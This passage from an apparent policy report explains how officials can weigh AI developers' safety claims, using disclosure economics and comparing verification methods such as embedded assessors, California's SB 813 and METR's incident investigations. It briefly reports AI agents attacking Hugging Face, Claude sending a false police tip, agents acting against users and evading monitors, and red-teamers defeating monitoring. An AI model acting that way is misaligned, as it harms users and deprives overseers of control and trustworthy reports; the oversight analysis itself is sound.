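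Silence from any of these companies could not reassure an official who would act on a 1% chance of danger. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, silence would bring the chance below 1% only if the developer reported in more than about 91% of dangerous situations.

### Several witnesses, one source

To combine independent pieces of evidence, an official can turn the starting chance into odds and multiply by each likelihood ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Reports from three independent witnesses, each with a ratio of 4, make the odds 64 to 9, or about 88%. But if two of the witnesses are only repeating what the third told them, the official should multiply by 4 only once, which makes the chance about 31%.

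Witnesses are independent if an error by one would not make the others more likely to be wrong. News articles about California's lawsuit are not independent, because they all depend on the state's figure of 80 incidents, which came from OpenAI. Repetition can also add errors. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) gives the number as 81 in its title but as at least 80 in its text. It also counts the Hugging Face attack among incidents that OpenAI "never disclosed", although OpenAI had disclosed it in July.

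Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's transcripts are much closer to independent, since different companies recorded them on different machines. The written reports on the attack are somewhere in between. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI had the right to redact METR's report, so it presumably saw that one in advance. Where the two reports agree, it may be partly because OpenAI had read METR's.

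### Admissions, reassurances and warnings

Nobody knows the real likelihood ratios, but some kinds of statement clearly deserve higher ones than others. Anthropic's admission about the false police tip is very strong evidence that Claude sent it, but much weaker evidence that Claude did nothing worse.

METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods show why a reassuring risk rating is weaker evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company publishes a "low" rating in 95% of safe situations and 70% of dangerous ones. That rating would then lower the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to about 8%.

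General warnings are weak evidence when the speaker stands to gain from alarming people. In the last row of the table, a developer warns of danger in 30% of safe situations, and its warning raises the estimated chance of danger to only 18%. A warning that a government can test in secret, such as a claimed attack on a cipher, deserves more weight because a false one is likely to fail the test.

Insiders' statements vary most in their value as evidence. A specific account can be almost as valuable as an admission, but a prediction of catastrophe is weaker evidence because a sincere person could make one whether or not the company's current models were dangerous.

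### Why silence should look bad when claims can be checked

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that if sellers can prove what they know about a product, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

Suppose each AI developer has a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally common, and can either prove its score or keep it private. If nobody disclosed, an official would assume each developer had the average score of 50, so developers above 50 would gain by disclosing. Those still silent would then average 25, so everyone above 25 would disclose as well. This continues until only developers with the lowest possible score have nothing to gain from disclosing, and the official learns almost every score without compelling anyone to report.

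This result depends on several assumptions that fail for AI developers:

- **The official knows that the developer has the information.** OpenAI's silence about the Hugging Face attack was at first innocent.
- **Disclosure is free.** A company's report can become an admission in a lawsuit or reveal trade secrets. If disclosing cost the equivalent of 10 points, developers with scores below 20 would stay silent.
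- **Every developer wants to look as safe as possible.** A company selling a model's hacking ability may want some customers to think it is dangerous.
- **The official can check the claim.** A victim can confirm a break-in, but nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden goals.

In 1985, the economist Ronald Dye examined what happens when the first assumption fails. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a developer does not know its own score. Half of the silent developers will then not know their scores, which will average 50, and the other half will know that they scored below 33, with an average of about 17. So the official should assume that any silent developer scored about 33. A developer that knows it scored 20 benefits from staying silent, because the official cannot tell it apart from developers that do not know their scores.

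Better monitoring catches more incidents and also makes a developer's silence more informative. If an official knows that the developer would have noticed a serious breach, the developer can no longer excuse concealing it by claiming ignorance.

### Why claims nobody can check lose information

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what happens when a speaker knows something the listener cannot check and the two want somewhat different things.

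Suppose the danger from a model can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and only the developer knows the level. An official wants a response that matches the danger, while the developer always prefers one that is 10 points milder. If the official believed exact figures, the developer would understate the danger by 10. The official would learn to add 10 back, the developer would then subtract more, and exact figures would soon be useless.

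Vague words can be credible even when exact figures are not. In the most informative stable outcome here, the developer says "low" for any danger below 70 and "high" for anything above. The official responds to each word with the average of its range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". At a danger of exactly 70, the developer wants a response of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it has no reason to prefer one word. But if the developer wanted a response at least 25 points milder than the official did, its words would carry no information.

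In this example, both sides are rational and the developer knows the exact danger, yet "low" covers most of the scale. So an official reading a real risk report should ask how great the danger would have to be before the company used a different word.

Real developers do not fit this model exactly either. The model assumes no penalty for lying, but SB 53 and securities law punish some false statements, and a developer that expects to deal with the same officials for years has a reputation to protect. This makes real statements more informative. But they are also less informative in other ways, because developers often do not know how dangerous their AI systems are, and officials do not know how far a company's interests differ from their own, or even whether it wants to seem safer or more dangerous.

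### Ways of checking

A developer has less room to slant a claim that outsiders can check. No method is strong on all four of access, independence, speed and cost.

| Method | Access | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Whatever the company hands over or a court enforces | High, since the state chooses the questions | Weeks, or much longer if the company resists | Lawyers and technical experts for the state |
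| On-site investigation of the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts and nine interviews, but not the main model | Partial: unpaid, but OpenAI supplied the data and could redact | About six weeks from the attack to the report | Three investigators, six days on site and about $400,000 in computing credits |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Partial, since OpenAI controls access | Six weeks for one pilot, four months for another | Computing and workspace, plus assessors' salaries |
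| Organisations designated under California's SB 813 | Whatever the developer agrees to | State criteria, but developers may choose and pay them | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Developers may pay market rates |
| Proposed root-cause investigations | Models, transcripts, staff and training data | Outsiders lead the investigation or review it closely | Weeks or months | Probably the highest per incident |

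A subpoena is the only method in the table that does not need the developer's consent. But California's attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoena with public information and redacted messages. Lawyers also may not know which logs to ask for, though they could use technical investigators to write a better request.

Outsiders can work quickly when a company wants them to. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, records pre-release tests that took between eight days and about three weeks. Such tests may not cover the version that reaches the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

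Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and would get more work if its recommendation were followed, but its point is still sound because the model behind most of the attack was never released.

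### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo will examine whether models might secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. Six people will spend four months on this, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR plans to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation.

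Goodfire, which studies the computations inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.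 That rule could deter people who know about a problem from coming forward. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

By 4 December, Apollo had also complained. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

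Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out that group's terms in detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. An official reading the public report therefore could not learn about the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, and the published terms do not mention giving it to any government.

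But Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can also disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something employees told it, though it can publish the information itself only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. In Grossman and Milgrom's terms, these rights make silence more informative, because readers know that OpenAI received a specific question and chose not to answer.

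Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit. But an official considering an emergency order would need to know about a problem before it was fixed, so assessors would need permission to tell the government first.

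### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law creates "independent verification organisations", which are AI auditors that the state has recognised as competent to assess risk. Its sponsor's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and no developer has to hire one of these auditors.

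The text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria for recognising auditors. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough expertise and is free of the assessed company's control. A developer may pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for deciding whether to suspend or remove an organisation over conflicts of interest, misrepresentations or lapses in cybersecurity.

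SB 813 gives assessors no right to enter a company or demand its records. Each recognised organisation must send the state an annual report on its own methods, funding and governance, but need not report what it found at any developer. The law will therefore help officials judge whether an assessor is competent, but may not tell them what the assessor found.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers might seek audits to strengthen their defence, but a victim can still argue that the audit missed something. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence.

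### METR's root-cause investigations

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that developers keep systematic records of incidents and let outsiders lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether they deceived anyone or would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the cause, such as a training run that had rewarded similar behaviour, and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

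For this, METR wants investigators to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR's own investigators arrived at OpenAI the next day under terms that allowed much less.

A full investigation could take weeks or months, which is too slow for many emergencies. METR suggests narrower first inquiries that establish basic facts sooner. An official could use the narrower inquiry to decide whether to pause a system, and the full investigation to decide when to let it resume.

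METR also favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing one model when it goes on sale. METR (2026) reports that its first such assessment let it reach a conclusion about risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The resulting May report documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The developers supplied much of the information, so 44 is a minimum, but a single outside group did at least apply the same definition to several companies.

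### The Carnegie report's advice

In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and the other writers recommend combining trust with verification. Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies would check that evidence. The writers argue that this suits a fast-changing technology because each round of disclosure can inform the next rule.

SB 53 requires companies to disclose information, but so far the state has few tools for checking it. The writers want California to strengthen its network of evaluators and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, at which point a quarterly summary could be badly out of date by the time anyone read it.

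### Secrecy, capture and expense

Developers reasonably object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or details of unpatched flaws. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Outside tests can also go wrong. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the public internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular.

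Assessors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and devices, as Transluce will. METR accepts that developers may review reports for confidential details. It also argues that checking some claims, such as those about whether models are merely learning to evade monitors, requires deep access to internal systems. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would protect both sides. Evaluators need secrecy too, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its model to answer them.

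A developer could also make tampering with incident records easy to detect by sending the state a cryptographic hash of each day's logs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it reveals nothing useful about the file's contents. If anyone later altered the logs, the code would no longer match. A matching code would not prove that the logs were accurate to begin with.

Evaluators' ties to developers create a real danger of capture, in which a watchdog starts serving the industry it watches. Even the Carnegie report has a co-author who works for Transluce, which stands to gain from wider use of outside assessors. Refusing payment helps, as do the conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols, although OpenAI wrote those rules itself. A law would go further than SB 813 does if it had the state assign assessors, as the governor's expert panel suggested, and guaranteed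 them access.

AI companies could also capture the state. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on its standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may catch each other's evasions, but they share an interest in standards that are easy to meet. The groups must also include AI safety experts, and the state must publish the criteria, so outsiders can at least object to weak ones.

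For the largest developers, expense is the weakest of the three objections. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic took in that much revenue roughly every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026. Useful checks can also be small. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. One METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March.

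A full investigation could ruin a small developer financially. That is a reason to reserve the most expensive kind for serious incidents or pay for it from a common fund. Skilled investigators may be harder to find than money. METR is expected to review Anthropic's risk reports, assess OpenAI's training and investigate incidents, and even a well-funded group can send its best people to only one company at a time.
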